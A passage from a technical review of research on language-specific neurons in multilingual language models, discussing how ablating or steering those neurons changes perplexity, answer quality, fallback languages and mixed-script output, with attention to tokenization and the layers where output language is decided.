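| Arabic | 9.4% | 309% | 109% |
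| Indonesian | 3.1% | 1,498% | 6% |

For comparison, switching off a random 10% of neurons raised perplexity by 10–13% in every language. The Arabic neurons are much less selective than the other languages' neurons, since switching them off raised perplexity by at least 47% in each of the other eight languages.

Switching off about 3% of neurons raised perplexity by about 20% in both English and French. Yet BLOOM kept writing English without its English neurons, but switched to Spanish without its French ones. The comparison is rough, with only three prompts per language, but it suggests that the size of a rise in perplexity is a poor guide to whether the output language will change.

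Part of the reason may be that perplexity is measured by giving the model the correct preceding text at every step, even when it predicted that text badly. When the model generates text, its own tokens become the input for the next step. One Spanish word in a French sentence makes another Spanish word more likely, so a small shift in probability can end in a complete change of language.

Newer models show the same diagonal pattern. In *Decodable But Not Detachable*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) set to zero the 2% of neurons most skewed towards each of four domains (English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code) in three models trained to follow instructions. They measured the rise in average negative log-probability per token and subtracted the rise from switching off the same number of random neurons. An increase of 1 in this measure multiplies perplexity by about 2.7. The average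 rise for the domain whose neurons were switched off was 1.82 in Qwen2.5 1.5B, 2.19 in Llama 3.2 3B and 3.37 in Mistral 7B. The average for the other domains was close to zero in all three models.

The largest rise was 8.58, for Chinese in Mistral, which means that perplexity was more than 5,000 times as high as after random ablation. English was practically unchanged, with a rise of 0.013. At such a high perplexity, the model gives the correct Chinese tokens almost no probability, so it would be very surprising if it still wrote normal Chinese, but the experiment doesn't show what it would write instead.

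A set of neurons may leave out much of what the model uses for a language, even if switching the set off harms only that language. *How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?* (2025) also finds that switching off a language's neurons does the most damage to that language, and that the damage grows when the researchers also switch off neurons shared between several languages. Other languages still suffer little.

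### Scores for whole answers

The damage is less confined to the targeted language when GPT-4 scores complete answers. Tang and colleagues took open-ended chatbot questions from the Vicuna set, left out maths and coding, and translated the rest into six languages. Each row of this table gives LLaMA-2 70B's scores for questions in one language. The score with that language's own neurons switched off is in bold.

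| Language of the questions | No neurons off | Random off | Chinese off | French off | Spanish off | Vietnamese off | Indonesian off | Japanese off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 4.30 | 4.18 | **2.46** | 3.69 | 3.51 | 3.93 | 3.67 | 3.21 |
| French | 4.19 | 4.22 | 3.56 | **2.50** | 2.57 | 3.19 | 3.10 | 3.69 |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 3.35 | 2.96 | 2.29 | **2.01** | 2.49 | 2.67 | 3.07 |
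| Vietnamese | 3.70 | 3.53 | 3.64 | 3.01 | 3.14 | **2.74** | 3.21 | 3.49 |
| Indonesian | 4.16 | 4.42 | 3.56 | 3.59 | 3.34 | 3.59 | **2.84** | 3.37 |
| Japanese | 2.86 | 2.99 | 2.31 | 2.76 | 2.56 | 2.74 | 2.80 | **1.84** |

Each language scores lowest when its own neurons are switched off. French, for example, falls from 4.19 to 2.50 and Japanese from 2.86 to 1.84, whereas switching off random neurons never changes a score by more than 0.26. This suggests that the neurons matter for answering in these languages.

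The effects are not very specific to the target language, however. On average, the target language loses 1.39 points and each of the others loses 0.63, which is far more than they lose when random neurons are switched off. Switching off the Spanish neurons lowers the French score by 1.62 points and the Spanish score by only 1.50. The Vietnamese neurons affect French and Spanish slightly more than Vietnamese, and the Japanese neurons affect Chinese slightly more than Japanese, although Japanese had the lowest score initially. Tang and colleagues didn't include English questions, so the table doesn't show whether English scores fell too.

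Some of the lost points may be due to answers in the wrong language. Even before the ablation, LLaMA-2 70B answered French questions in French only 73% of the time and Chinese questions in Chinese 87% of the time. Tang and colleagues don't report these rates after ablation alone, so we can't tell how much of the fall from 4.19 to 2.50 comes from language switching.

Armstrong and colleagues also found harm that didn't show up in perplexity when they tested the models on 150 maths problems in English. Switching off the Chinese neurons made no real difference in Mistral, which solved 35% of the problems, compared with 34% after switching off random neurons. Llama 3.2 solved only 19%, compared with 29% after switching off random neurons. The sample is small, but the result suggests that a language may be harmed even when its perplexity hasn't changed.

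On multiple-choice tests, the damage can be slight even in the target language. In *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models*, replacing LAPE neurons' activations with averages from other languages lowered Llama 3.1 8B's reading-comprehension accuracy in the target language by only 2.75 percentage points on average, from 47%. Random guessing would score 25%. *CRANE* also reports small changes from masking LAPE neurons in LLaMA-2 7B. These tests require the model to understand a language but not to write it, so free text could be damaged much more.

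### Summaries, and the neurons in the final layers

The largest loss on a writing task was in news summarization, after Zhao and colleagues switched off the 0.13% of neurons that PLND had selected. Vicuna's scores fell in all four languages, from 61.1 to 0.00 in Chinese, 20.8 to 0.42 in Russian, 14.2 to 0.83 in French and 10.4 to 0.24 in Spanish. Mistral's average fell from 25.8 to 0.21.

The score measures overlap with a reference summary in the article's language, so a good English summary of a Chinese article would also score close to zero. The French and Spanish results suggest something worse than a change of language, because an English summary of a French article would normally share at least some names and numbers with the reference, and these summaries had almost no overlap. This is consistent with the researchers' description that the models failed to generate meaningful content.

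Zhao and colleagues then switched off only the language-specific neurons in the final layers, which they believe turn the model's answer into the language of the question. These were the last two of Vicuna's 32 layers and the last three of Mistral's 32. The average score outside English fell by just 1.1 points in Vicuna and 1.5 in Mistral, while English didn't get worse. They regard this difference as support for their account of the final layers, but the effect is tiny compared with the collapse when they switched off the neurons in all layers.

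Few of these summaries can have changed language. The largest drop was for Chinese in Mistral, which fell 3.6 points from 56.4. Even if switching to English caused that whole drop, only about 6% of the summaries would have switched, assuming an English summary scores about zero against a Chinese reference.

The choice of layers may have kept the effect small. Zhao and colleagues tried the last two, three and four layers, but they compared them on reading-comprehension questions in Chinese, where the model has to write very little. Vicuna's accuracy fell by 1.4 points with two layers, 1.0 with three and 0.9 with four, so the results were similar. If they had compared the options on summaries, they might have chosen more layers and seen a larger drop.

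## Which language does the model turn to instead?

The replacement language varies. LLaMA-2 answered the Everest question in English when its Chinese neurons were off, but BLOOM went from French to Spanish. Gurgurov and colleagues tested what happens when the lost language is English itself. They gave 70 English questions from the Vicuna set to Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral-Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model. They switched off the neurons of one widely used language after another, starting with English, and recorded which languages the models wrote.

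### Switching off one language after another

The researchers had selected the neurons with LAPE, using text in 21 languages. Llama's answers changed as follows:

| Neurons switched off | Languages that appeared |
|---|---|
| English | Spanish, French and Russian, "in a few cases" |
| English and French | Mainly Russian, with some Italian, Spanish and Arabic |
| Also Spanish, Italian and Portuguese | Russian, Arabic and Chinese |
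| Also German, Russian and Arabic | Thai, Vietnamese and Chinese |

Mistral-Nemo behaved similarly, with a slightly different order. The paper's text gives no percentages for this order, but the phrase "in a few cases" suggests that most answers were still in English after the first step. Some English, Spanish and French answers persisted even when the neurons for those languages were off. Gurgurov and colleagues take this as a sign of the model's strong built-in preference for these languages.

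To produce these changes, the researchers had to set the neurons below zero. They used −1 in Llama and −2.5 in Mistral-Nemo, where no value from 0 to −2 had the desired effect. Both models compute the gate with SiLU, a function that never falls below about −0.28. If the researchers overwrote the gate's output, as their description suggests, they gave the neurons values that never occur in normal use. The fallback order may therefore reflect a strong push away from English rather than just the absence of some English neurons, and it might change with the size of the push.

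The last row of the table is the least reliable. Thai and Vietnamese are not among the 21 languages, so neither had a set of neurons to switch off, and both were bound to be less affected than German or Arabic. However, the researchers don't mention switching off Japanese, Korean or Dutch neurons either, and none of these languages appears in their description of the answers. By this stage, the neurons of eight languages were set to −1, which makes garbled text more likely, and an automatic classifier assigns a language even to garbled text.

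### From a lower score to another language

Switching off language-specific neurons can change the output language without raising the scores of words in the new language. As an invented example, suppose a model is about to write the first word of its reply to a French question, and its vocabulary has only one suitable word in each of three languages. The French word has a score of 6, the English word 4 and the Spanish word 3. The model converts these scores to probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all three.

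| | French | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| French score lowered by 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| French score lowered by 4 | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 |

A model that always picks the most likely token starts in French unless the French score drops by more than 2, in which case it starts in English. Gurgurov and colleagues generated text this way, so zero ablation may have weakened English in their models without any visible effect. Xie and colleagues found a similar threshold when they activated neurons instead. The probabilities of target-language tokens usually rose, but often not enough to make one of them the most likely, so the output language stayed the same.

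English is 2.7 times as likely as Spanish in every row of the table. An ablation that lowers only the French score can't change the order of the other languages, so the model falls back to whichever language was already second. Spanish would be the fallback only if it was already second, or if the ablation also lowered the English score or raised the Spanish one.

### What decides which language comes second?

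The most common explanation is that the model turns to whichever remaining language had the most training text. That would be English, or the next most common language if the English neurons are the ones switched off.

There is good evidence that English is the default. In *Neural FOXP2*, Saha, Joshi and colleagues (2026) gave LLaMA-3 8B prompts that only weakly indicated a language, then compared the total probability of English tokens with the totals for Hindi, Spanish, French and German at each of the first three steps of the reply. English had the higher total in every comparison. In two models studied in *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), removing the direction for the current language from the residual stream reliably brought back English. Pushing the models towards English was also much easier than pushing them away from it. *Steering the Language Axis* hypothesizes that models are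 biased towards English because it dominates their training text, and that the late layers must counteract this bias to keep a reply in Chinese or Spanish.

Qian and Scherrer (2026) found a default English signal in the intermediate layers of three models in *Language Defaults Before Content*. The signal appeared before the content of the answer, and the final language was settled only in later layers.

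None of this shows whether the amount of training text also determines the order of the languages below English. Spanish, French and Russian are all common on the web, which fits the first row of Gurgurov and colleagues' results. But German is also common, and it is missing from every row, even though its neurons were on until the last step. BLOOM is a clearer counterexample, because it switched from French to Spanish after all three of Zeng and colleagues' French prompts, even though English made up 34% of its training text and Spanish only 12%.

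BLOOM's output language is easier to explain if models switch to a language close to the one whose neurons are switched off. Zeng and colleagues describe BLOOM's output as interference between French and Spanish. Tezuka and Inoue also report switches to a close language, such as from Japanese to Chinese, after ablating neurons selected by a different method.

Closeness explains the replacement language less well when the model loses English. The nearest relatives of English among the 21 languages are Dutch, Afrikaans, German and the Scandinavian languages, and none of them appears in the results for Llama. If French counts as close because it shares so much vocabulary with English, then almost any common European language could count as close. Testing this explanation requires researchers to choose a measure of closeness before they see the output.

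Being closely related to the switched-off language can also make a language less likely to replace it. Gurgurov and colleagues found that related languages share many of their neurons. In Llama, for example, Swedish and Danish have 290 in common, more than two-thirds of each set. Switching off the French neurons may therefore also weaken Spanish, which could explain why Llama turned mainly to Russian at that step, even though the Spanish neurons had not yet been targeted. But this effect may be small, since *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* reports that the neurons French and Spanish share contribute only marginally in the same model. Those that Chinese and Japanese share matter much more. Replacing the activations of 232 of them with averages from other languages made both languages much harder for the model to predict.

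A third possible explanation is that the model turns to languages with the same script. If so, Llama should have moved from English to other languages in the Latin alphabet for as long as any remained. Its Spanish and French output at the first step fits this. But at the second step it turned mainly to Russian, even though its neurons for Spanish, Italian, Portuguese and German were still on.

Sharing a script with the switched-off language may instead make a language a less likely replacement. Gurgurov and colleagues found that Latin-script languages share very few neurons with languages in other scripts, so switching off each Latin-script language could have weakened the remaining ones while leaving Russian, Arabic and Chinese almost intact. This explanation fits the second and third rows of the table better than the idea that the model favors languages in the same script. Vietnamese, which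 uses the Latin alphabet, is an exception in the last row, but the experiment never targeted it.

The number of neurons in each set could explain why some languages persist. A language with few neurons to switch off should lose less, and LAPE finds far fewer for English than for any other language:

| Llama 3.1 neurons | English | French | Spanish | Russian | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAPE keeps the top 1% | 61 | 269 | 298 | 394 | 681 |
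| LAPE keeps the top 5% | 151 | 1,786 | 1,717 | 1,546 | 2,286 |

At 1%, English, French and Spanish, the three languages that persisted, have the smallest neuron sets along with German. At 5%, French and Spanish both have more neurons than Russian, so set size could explain only why English persisted. The paper's account of the fallback experiment doesn't include the percentage used.

Set size is a strong explanation for English in particular. Ablating LAPE's English neurons does no measurable damage to English in this model, so the model may have kept answering in English simply because most of the neurons that support English were still on. The questions were also in English, which would favour English answers whatever happened to the neurons. Neither point explains why Spanish and French answers persisted.

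Training text is the best explanation for why models fall back on English when another language's neurons are switched off, but not for what happens in BLOOM or when English's own neurons are switched off. Overlap between neuron sets might explain Llama's early move to Russian, though the evidence is indirect. A useful test would be to rank the languages by their probabilities in the unmodified model, as Saha and colleagues' measure allows, and then check whether the second-ranked language becomes the fallback.

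### How the first word affects the rest

The calculation above covers only one word, but each word the model writes affects the next. Text that starts in English usually continues in English, so the model has learned to give English words higher scores after an English word.

To continue the invented example, suppose the French score is down to 2 and the model has written an English word. If that word raises the next English score from 4 to 6, the probability of English rises from 0.67 to 0.94, while Spanish has 0.05 and French 0.02. Switching the French neurons back on would restore the French score to 6, but that would now only equal the English score. Switching the neurons off briefly at the start of a reply could therefore affect the reply's language long after they are working normally again.

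A switch can also happen later in the reply. If a model samples its tokens at random and each token has a 1% chance of starting a switch, the chance of at least one switch in 100 tokens is 63%. A model that always picks the most likely token doesn't switch by chance, but it can still switch wherever a token in its current language is only slightly more likely than one in another language. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* calls the positions where the language changes "confusion points" and finds that they are central to wrong-language output in unmodified models.

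BLOOM's switch from "la création de la" to "tierra" is a plausible example of such a position. "De la" is the same in French and Spanish, so the next word could be in either language without breaking the phrase. Closely related languages share many such positions. This may be part of why BLOOM moved to Spanish rather than English, which would have broken the phrase more abruptly.

The words the model has already written don't fully determine which language it continues in, because the prompt is still part of the input. In the Everest answer, LLaMA-2 wrote a whole sentence in English and then returned to Chinese, the language of the question, even though its Chinese neurons were still off.

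### Choosing the replacement language

If the fallback language is the one with the next-highest score, raising another language's score should change the outcome. Gurgurov and colleagues tested this in a second experiment, which they call language forcing. They used six short questions about everyday subjects, such as the weather, the current year and the model's name, in each of the 21 languages.

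For each question, the experiment used each of the 21 languages in turn as the target language for the answer. In one condition, the only intervention was activating the target language's neurons. The other condition also switched off the neurons of the question's language, setting them to zero in Llama and −2.5 in Mistral-Nemo. FastText then identified the language of the answer.

With the top 5% of neurons in Llama, activation alone succeeded in 43.3% of cases, and activation with ablation in 55.4%. Another version of the paper gives much lower rates for the same comparison, 22.1% and 28.1%. It is unclear why the versions differ so much, but in both, ablation increases the number of successes by just over a quarter. In the version with the lower rates, ablation added between 6 and 9 percentage points at every share of neurons tested from 1% to 5%. Weakening the question's language evidently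 helps, as expected from the invented example. But the experiment had no condition with ablation alone, so it doesn't show which language Llama would have used without activation.

The effect was much weaker in Mistral-Nemo, at 8.3% with activation alone and 11.4% with both, and even these figures may overstate it. The percentages match fractions of 2,646, the number of combinations of six questions, 21 question languages and 21 desired languages. In 126 of these, the desired language was already the language of the question, so a model that ignored the intervention and always answered in the language of the question would score 4.8%.

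Chinese, Korean, Japanese and German were among the easiest languages to force, while languages that probably had less training text were harder. This supports the idea that the amount of training text affects which languages can serve as replacements. Tibetan has the largest set of language-specific neurons in Llama but was not among the easiest, so having many of these neurons is not enough to make a language easy to force.

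Six short questions are a narrow basis for these conclusions. For any one pair of languages, a single answer changes the success rate by 17 percentage points. The questions also invite stock replies, and some answers can be too short for fastText to identify their language reliably. For example, "2023" fully answers the question about the year but belongs to no particular language. A sentence in the right language counts as a success even if it has nothing to do with the question. The 2,646 trials also have little variety for their number, because the 21 versions of each question are translations of the same sentence.

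*CLaS-Bench* (2026), co-written by Gurgurov, addresses most of these problems. It has 70 open-ended questions in 32 languages, with translations corrected by native speakers. Each method's score combines how often the answers are in the desired language with how relevant they are, as rated by another model, and is low if either part is low. In the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, steering with LAPE neurons scored an average of 80.1 out of 100, compared with 67.7 for asking in English for the desired language.

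The LAPE scores ranged from 98.8 for English to 7.6 for Tibetan, so the contrast between languages with much and little training text appears again with better questions. The ranking of the methods, however, was reversed. With the six questions, adding activations to language-specific neurons had worked better in Llama than DiffMean, which adds the difference between the average activations in different languages. In *CLaS-Bench*, DiffMean scored 84.5 and LAPE 80.1. This may be partly because the researchers applied DiffMean to the whole residual stream in *CLaS-Bench*. *CLaS-Bench* treats switching off the other languages' neurons as an optional part of the LAPE method and reports the best settings, so it is unclear how much ablation contributed to LAPE's score.

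## Why does ablation produce mixed-script text?

In the Everest answer, LLaMA-2 put Latin letters in the middle of a Chinese name. A model that has fallen back on another language should write whole words of that language. This mixing is easier to understand if the neurons are tied to a writing system rather than to a language. Verma and colleagues tested this idea in two Llama models, with 1 and 8 billion parameters, and two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion. They changed the script of a text or the order of its words, then checked whether LAPE still selected the same neurons.

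### Do the neurons respond to the language or the script?

For the script test, the researchers used a program to rewrite the same sentences in Latin letters, a process called romanisation. The Hindi for "tenants", किरायेदारों, becomes roughly "kirāyēdārōṁ", or "kirayedarom" without the accents. They ran LAPE on the original texts and on each romanised version, in eleven languages including English and Spanish.

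Verma and colleagues compared the language-specific neurons found using original text with those found using romanised text. They measured the overlap by Jaccard similarity, the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. The average was about 0.11 in Llama-3.2-1B and 0.25 in Llama-3-8B. If the two sets are equally large, they share about 20% of their neurons in the smaller model and 40% in the larger one. Verma and colleagues call the sets nearly disjoint, which describes the smaller model better.

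The neurons that LAPE finds for romanised Hindi are mostly different from those it finds for Hindi in Devanagari. They also have almost no overlap with the English neurons, even though romanised Hindi and English use the same letters.

One objection is that the models may not understand romanised text. To check, the researchers had them translate it into English and scored the translations for similarity to a reference. In Llama-3-8B, the score for Russian fell only from 0.75 to 0.67 when the text was romanised, so poor understanding can hardly explain the separation in Russian. The score fell from 0.72 to 0.42 for Hindi and from 0.67 to 0.14 for Japanese, so poor understanding may partly explain the separation in those languages.

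The word-order test gave a very different result. Shuffling the words of each sentence destroys most of its grammar but keeps its words and script. In the larger models, the Jaccard similarity between the original and shuffled sets was about 0.60, so roughly three-quarters of the neurons appeared in both. In Llama-3.2-1B, the similarity often exceeded 0.7 for languages with distinctive scripts, such as Korean, Russian, Chinese and Thai. The Chinese and Thai figures may be too high, because neither language puts spaces between words. If the researchers split sentences at spaces before shuffling, they hardly changed the Chinese and Thai ones. The Korean and Russian figures are more reliable because those languages do use spaces.

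These tests show that the neurons LAPE selects depend much more on script than on word order. The model may still have neurons for Hindi itself rather than its script, because LAPE probably favours neurons that respond to script. It selects only neurons that are active on a large share of a language's tokens, and script is visible in nearly every token, whereas most points of grammar are not.

Evidence from sparse autoencoder features supports this more limited reading. Serbian is commonly written in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, compared the features that the same sentences activate in each. The Jaccard similarity was 0.58, against 0.28 for unrelated sentences in the two scripts, and it rose from 0.50 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 0.65 in the largest. Changing the script made slightly less difference than paraphrasing the sentence.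 A follow-up, *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026), found an overlap of 0.39 across languages, scripts and wordings, against 0.13 for a random baseline.

Both results can be right, because Karne counted all active features, including those that represent the topic, while Verma and colleagues counted only units that distinguish one language from others. Much of the model's processing may be the same in either script, even if the small part that LAPE selects is mostly specific to one script.

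### Zeroing the neurons that survive shuffling

Verma and colleagues then ablated several groups of neurons. They call two different groups "overlap neurons", those that survive shuffling and those that survive romanisation. A neuron that responds only to Devanagari can survive shuffling but not romanisation.

They set the neurons that survive shuffling to zero in all layers at once. The table shows perplexity as a multiple of its normal value, averaged over 100 examples per language. The figures in brackets show the result of setting an equal number of random neurons to zero.

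| Language | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 2.79 (1.06) | 4.35 (1.02) | 1.11 (0.95) |
| Chinese | 1.22 (0.96) | 1.24 (0.99) | 0.84 (0.15) |
| French | 1.12 (1.03) | 0.96 (0.96) | 1.55 (0.95) |
| English | 1.12 (0.95) | 0.93 (0.99) | 3.05 (0.31) |

In the Llama models, Hindi degraded by far the most. Zeroing the Hindi neurons that LAPE had selected only on unshuffled text had little effect, with ratios of 1.08 in the small model and 0.86 in the larger one. Part of this contrast may arise because more neurons survive shuffling than do not.

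The Gemma figures are hard to interpret because the random controls are unstable. One random set cut Chinese perplexity to 0.15 times its normal value, and another raised it to 3.15 times. The Hindi result was also not statistically distinguishable from the control.

The text itself is more informative. Verma and colleagues gave the models the beginnings of Hindi and Chinese news sentences and print some of the continuations:

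| Model | What the ablated model wrote | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | "लockwood Garden के किरायedarों का मानना" | Latin letters within "Lockwood" and "tenants"; the grammar stays Hindi |
| Llama-3.2-1B | "कriminal charges were filed against them" | One Devanagari letter, then English |
| Llama-3.2-1B | "The 49-year-old Spaniard has been a regular" | English from the start |
| Gemma-2-2B | "पनाma पेpers" | Latin letters within "Panama Papers" |
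| Gemma-2-2B | "斯坦ford University Medical School" | Two Chinese characters of "Stanford", then English |

The same ablation produced mixed-script words, switches partway through a sentence and whole continuations in English. Cyrillic appeared as well as Latin script. One of Gemma's Hindi sentences, about a new medical device, contains the Russian word "простой", meaning "simple", just before the Hindi for "cheap". The word's meaning fits the sentence.

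When the researchers switched off random neurons, or the Hindi neurons that don't survive shuffling, scripts changed only between words, if at all. This is the best evidence that mixed-script words come from losing the Hindi neurons that do survive shuffling. But the researchers chose their examples as representative and don't report how many of the 100 continuations contained a mixed-script word.

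### Replacing the neurons tied to one script

Verma and colleagues used mean replacement on the neuron groups from the romanisation test. On Hindi text, they set each neuron to its average activation on English, and on English text, to its average on Hindi. The table again shows perplexity relative to normal.

| Model | Neurons replaced | Hindi | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Selected only in the original script | 0.31 | 1.50 |
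| Llama-3.2-1B | Survive romanisation | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Llama-3-8B | Selected only in the original script | 7.74 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3-8B | Survive romanisation | 1.06 | 0.95 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Selected only in the original script | 0.68 | 5.21 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Survive romanisation | 2.23 | 0.90 |

In the Llama models, random replacements gave perplexity ratios between 0.95 and 1.00. Replacing the neurons that survive romanisation had almost as little effect, but replacing those tied to the original script greatly raised or lowered perplexity. Gemma doesn't fit this pattern, because replacing the neurons that survive romanisation also had a large effect on Hindi.

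Some English neurons are "selected only in the original script", even though romanisation leaves English text unchanged. This is because romanisation changes the Hindi and Russian text that English is compared with. A neuron that responds to Latin letters distinguishes English from Hindi and Russian only while those languages are written in their own scripts. Many of these "English" neurons may therefore respond to the Latin script rather than to English.

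The paper's main conclusion is that neurons unaffected by changes in surface form matter most for generation. That is true of changes in word order, but in the Llama models the neurons unaffected by a change of script matter least. The detailed summary in the paper's appendix concludes that the neurons tied to script matter most, which is a better reading of the Llama results. This reading is still provisional, because the researchers used zero ablation for the groups from one test and mean replacement for those from the other. In the small model, the neurons unaffected by romanisation are also a minority of the Hindi set, so replacing them would be expected to have less effect.

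### Why did Hindi perplexity fall?

Verma and colleagues attribute the fall to 0.31 in the small model to continuations that turned into fluent English, and the rise to 7.74 in Llama-3-8B to continuations that sometimes switched to other languages, such as Bengali.

Both explanations assume that the researchers measured perplexity on the model's own output. But the researchers describe computing a normal and an ablated perplexity for each of the first 100 examples in a dataset, which most naturally means that they scored the same Hindi sentences twice. The 7.74 fits that reading, but the 0.31 doesn't. The researchers don't specify in the appendix which text they scored.

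The appendix gives the average change in perplexity in points as well as the ratio, and the point changes make the results harder to explain. In Llama-3.2-1B, Hindi perplexity fell by an average of 1,800 points, so it must have averaged more than 1,800 before the ablation. In English, a ratio of 1.50 goes with a rise of 1,177 points, which implies a perplexity of about 2,400 before the ablation. The other English results for this model imply nearly the same value.

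Even a model of this size usually has a perplexity in the tens on ordinary English news sentences, and a lower one on its own most likely continuations, so neither reading of the method explains values in the thousands. Omitting the start-of-text token or comparing each prediction with the wrong token could inflate the values, but both explanations are guesses.

Language switching also cannot explain every fall in perplexity. In Llama-3-8B, replacing the activations of English neurons with Hindi averages cut English perplexity to 0.82 of normal, even though the model has no more probable language to switch to.

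The ratios show that these neurons affect the model's predictions far more than random neurons do, but not whether its Hindi became better or worse, or by how much. The same limitation applies to the 2.79 from zero ablation, which comes from the same kind of calculation. The printed continuations are much stronger evidence than the perplexities for the claim that ablation breaks up words.

### How a switch can happen inside a word

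A model can change script within a word because it generates text one token at a time, and a word often consists of several tokens. If किरायेदारों were a single token, the model could not switch script partway through it.

Llama's tokenizer breaks Devanagari words into especially many pieces. Most vowels in this script are signs attached to a consonant, and Unicode, the standard that numbers characters, classifies these signs as marks rather than letters. *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) shows that many tokenizers first cut text into runs of letters, which splits a word at every vowel sign. Later steps can merge characters within a run but never across a cut, even if the tokenizer was trained on a lot of Hindi or Nepali.

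Llama-3's tokenizer, which Llama-3.2 shares, is one of these. It uses 3.76 tokens per word on Nepali, which is also written in Devanagari, but only 1.24 on English. Gemma-2's tokenizer doesn't make these cuts and uses 3.13 tokens per word on Nepali. *MorphTok* (2025) found that Hindi vowel signs stood alone as tokens 12,330 times in 1,024 sentences with Llama 3.1 and 2,157 times with Gemma-2.

The Llama hybrids break exactly where these cuts fall. In किरायedarों, the Latin letters begin where the vowel sign for "e" should be and end just before the signs of the final "-on". In lockwood, they replace everything from the first vowel sign onwards. In कriminal, they begin where Hindi would have the mark that joins the "k" to the "r". Tokenization is a simple explanation for these odd breaks, but this is an inference from three printed words.

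Tokens can also be smaller than a character. *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (2026) explains that a tokenizer trained on too little Devanagari may turn each of a character's three bytes into a separate token. A switch between those bytes would produce broken characters like the Chinese ones that Zeng and colleagues saw. In Llama-3, a token of Nepali text covers 4.84 bytes on average, so most tokens probably contain at least one whole character, which may be why these hybrids are readable.

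*Separate Before You Compress* (2026) hypothesizes that poor tokenization and poor data cause models to mix scripts. Tokenization can't be the whole cause here, because the unmodified model and the models with random neurons switched off used the same tokenizer and didn't produce hybrids. Tokenization creates points within a word where the script can change, and ablation makes a change more likely.

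A rough calculation shows how the two combine. Suppose the ablation creates a 5% chance of changing script at each token boundary inside a word. With 3.76 tokens per word, there are 2.76 such boundaries, so about 13% of words would become hybrids. A single-token word has no internal boundary and could not become one. Gemma-2's tokenizer would give about 10%, so it isn't surprising that Gemma produces hybrids too.

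Regmi and colleagues trained three small English–Nepali models that differ only in their tokenizers, so ablating the Nepali neurons in each would test this explanation directly. If tokenization matters as much as this explanation implies, ablation should produce fewer hybrids in a model whose tokenizer keeps words whole.

### Why Latin letters usually take over

Many of the mixed-script words still sound like the intended word. In किरायedarों, the Latin letters "edar" spell the correct Hindi sounds, and the "ma" in पनाma also sounds like the Devanagari it replaces. Ablation therefore seems to disrupt how the model spells the word while leaving its choice of word intact.

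*RomanLens* (Saji, Husain and colleagues, 2025) found evidence that models often represent words in Latin letters before writing them in another script. Saji and colleagues converted the residual stream at intermediate layers into token probabilities, which the model normally does only after the last layer. When LLaMA-2 7B translated the French word for "door" into Hindi, pieces of the romanised word "darwaza" appeared in layers 20 to 29, before the Devanagari did. These romanised pieces became more prominent as the model generated more of the word. Saji and colleagues suggest that language-specific neurons in the last few layers handle the native script.

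If that is right, switching off those neurons could let the romanised form through to the output. It would also explain why the words in the table start in Devanagari or Chinese and change to Latin partway through, rather than the reverse. But nobody has tested this link directly. Later layers may not use the information that can be read from an intermediate layer. Many of the hybrids are also names, such as Lockwood and Stanford, whose Latin letters could equally come from English. The word for "tenants" is better evidence, since the letters "edar" can't have come from its English translation.

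Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026), in *The Latin Substrate*, found other signs that Latin is the default script. They zeroed ten attention heads (separate units of an attention block) that influence the choice of script in Llama 3.1 8B. As a result, 20% of replies to Hindi prompts in Devanagari changed to Latin letters. The other 80% kept their script, so other parts of the model can evidently perform the same function. The ablation never turned Latin text into Devanagari.

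Latin tokens may also have a small built-in advantage. A token's score depends partly on the length of its vector in the output layer. In *Language Confusion Gate*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that the longest 5% of these vectors in Llama 3.1 8B include 5.95% of Latin tokens but only 1.34% of tokens in the group of scripts that includes Devanagari. When an ablation lowers the scores of Devanagari tokens, Latin tokens may therefore be more likely to outscore them. The researchers warn that vector length explains only some wrong-language output.

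None of this explains why the text so often becomes English rather than romanised Hindi. *The Latin Substrate* shows that a model's output can change script without changing language. By adding a vector to the residual stream, the researchers made the model answer a Devanagari question in romanised Hindi, beginning "Aapke samay prabandhan kaushal ko sudharne ke liye". The neurons that Verma and colleagues zeroed may support the Hindi language as well as its script.

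Alternatively, the change of script may come first and cause the change of language. In training text, Latin letters are followed by English far more often than by Hindi, so a few of them could make English the likelier continuation. This seems to happen in one of Llama's outputs. The unmodified model continues with the Hindi for "28-year-old Vidal three seasons ago". The ablated model writes "year-old" in a mixture of Bengali and Devanagari, then "vidal tien, who was previously a member of the Seville". "Tien" is close to "teen", the Hindi for "three", so the model appears to have written one more Hindi word in Latin letters before it continued in English.

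## Where in the model is the output language decided, and how does ablation disturb it?

Saji and colleagues found romanised Hindi in LLaMA-2's later layers, which suggests that the model selects a word before it selects the script. Similarly, in a common account of multilingual models, the early layers turn the input into a representation that is largely the same for every language, the middle layers process its meaning, and the late layers turn the result into words of one language.

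If this three-stage account is right, the effect of an ablation should depend on its depth. Ablating neurons in the early layers should make the model process the question incorrectly, even if it replies in the right language, while ablating neurons in the late layers should produce a sensible answer in the wrong language.

### Watching a word change language

Some of the evidence that languages share representations in the middle layers comes from comparing sentences. Zeng and colleagues recorded how BLOOM 7B's neurons responded to Bible verses in nine languages. In the first and last layers, two verses produced similar activations mainly if they were in the same language. In the middle layers, similarity depended less on language and more on meaning. Tezuka and Inoue found a similar pattern in the residual streams of Llama-3-8B, Mistral 7B and Aya Expanse 8B, although the representations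 of Japanese and Korean never fully merged with those of English.

The logit lens, which Saji and colleagues used to find the romanised Hindi, gives a more direct view. It takes the unembedding matrix, the weights that turn the final residual stream into token scores, and applies it to the residual stream after an earlier layer. This shows which token would score highest if the model stopped there.

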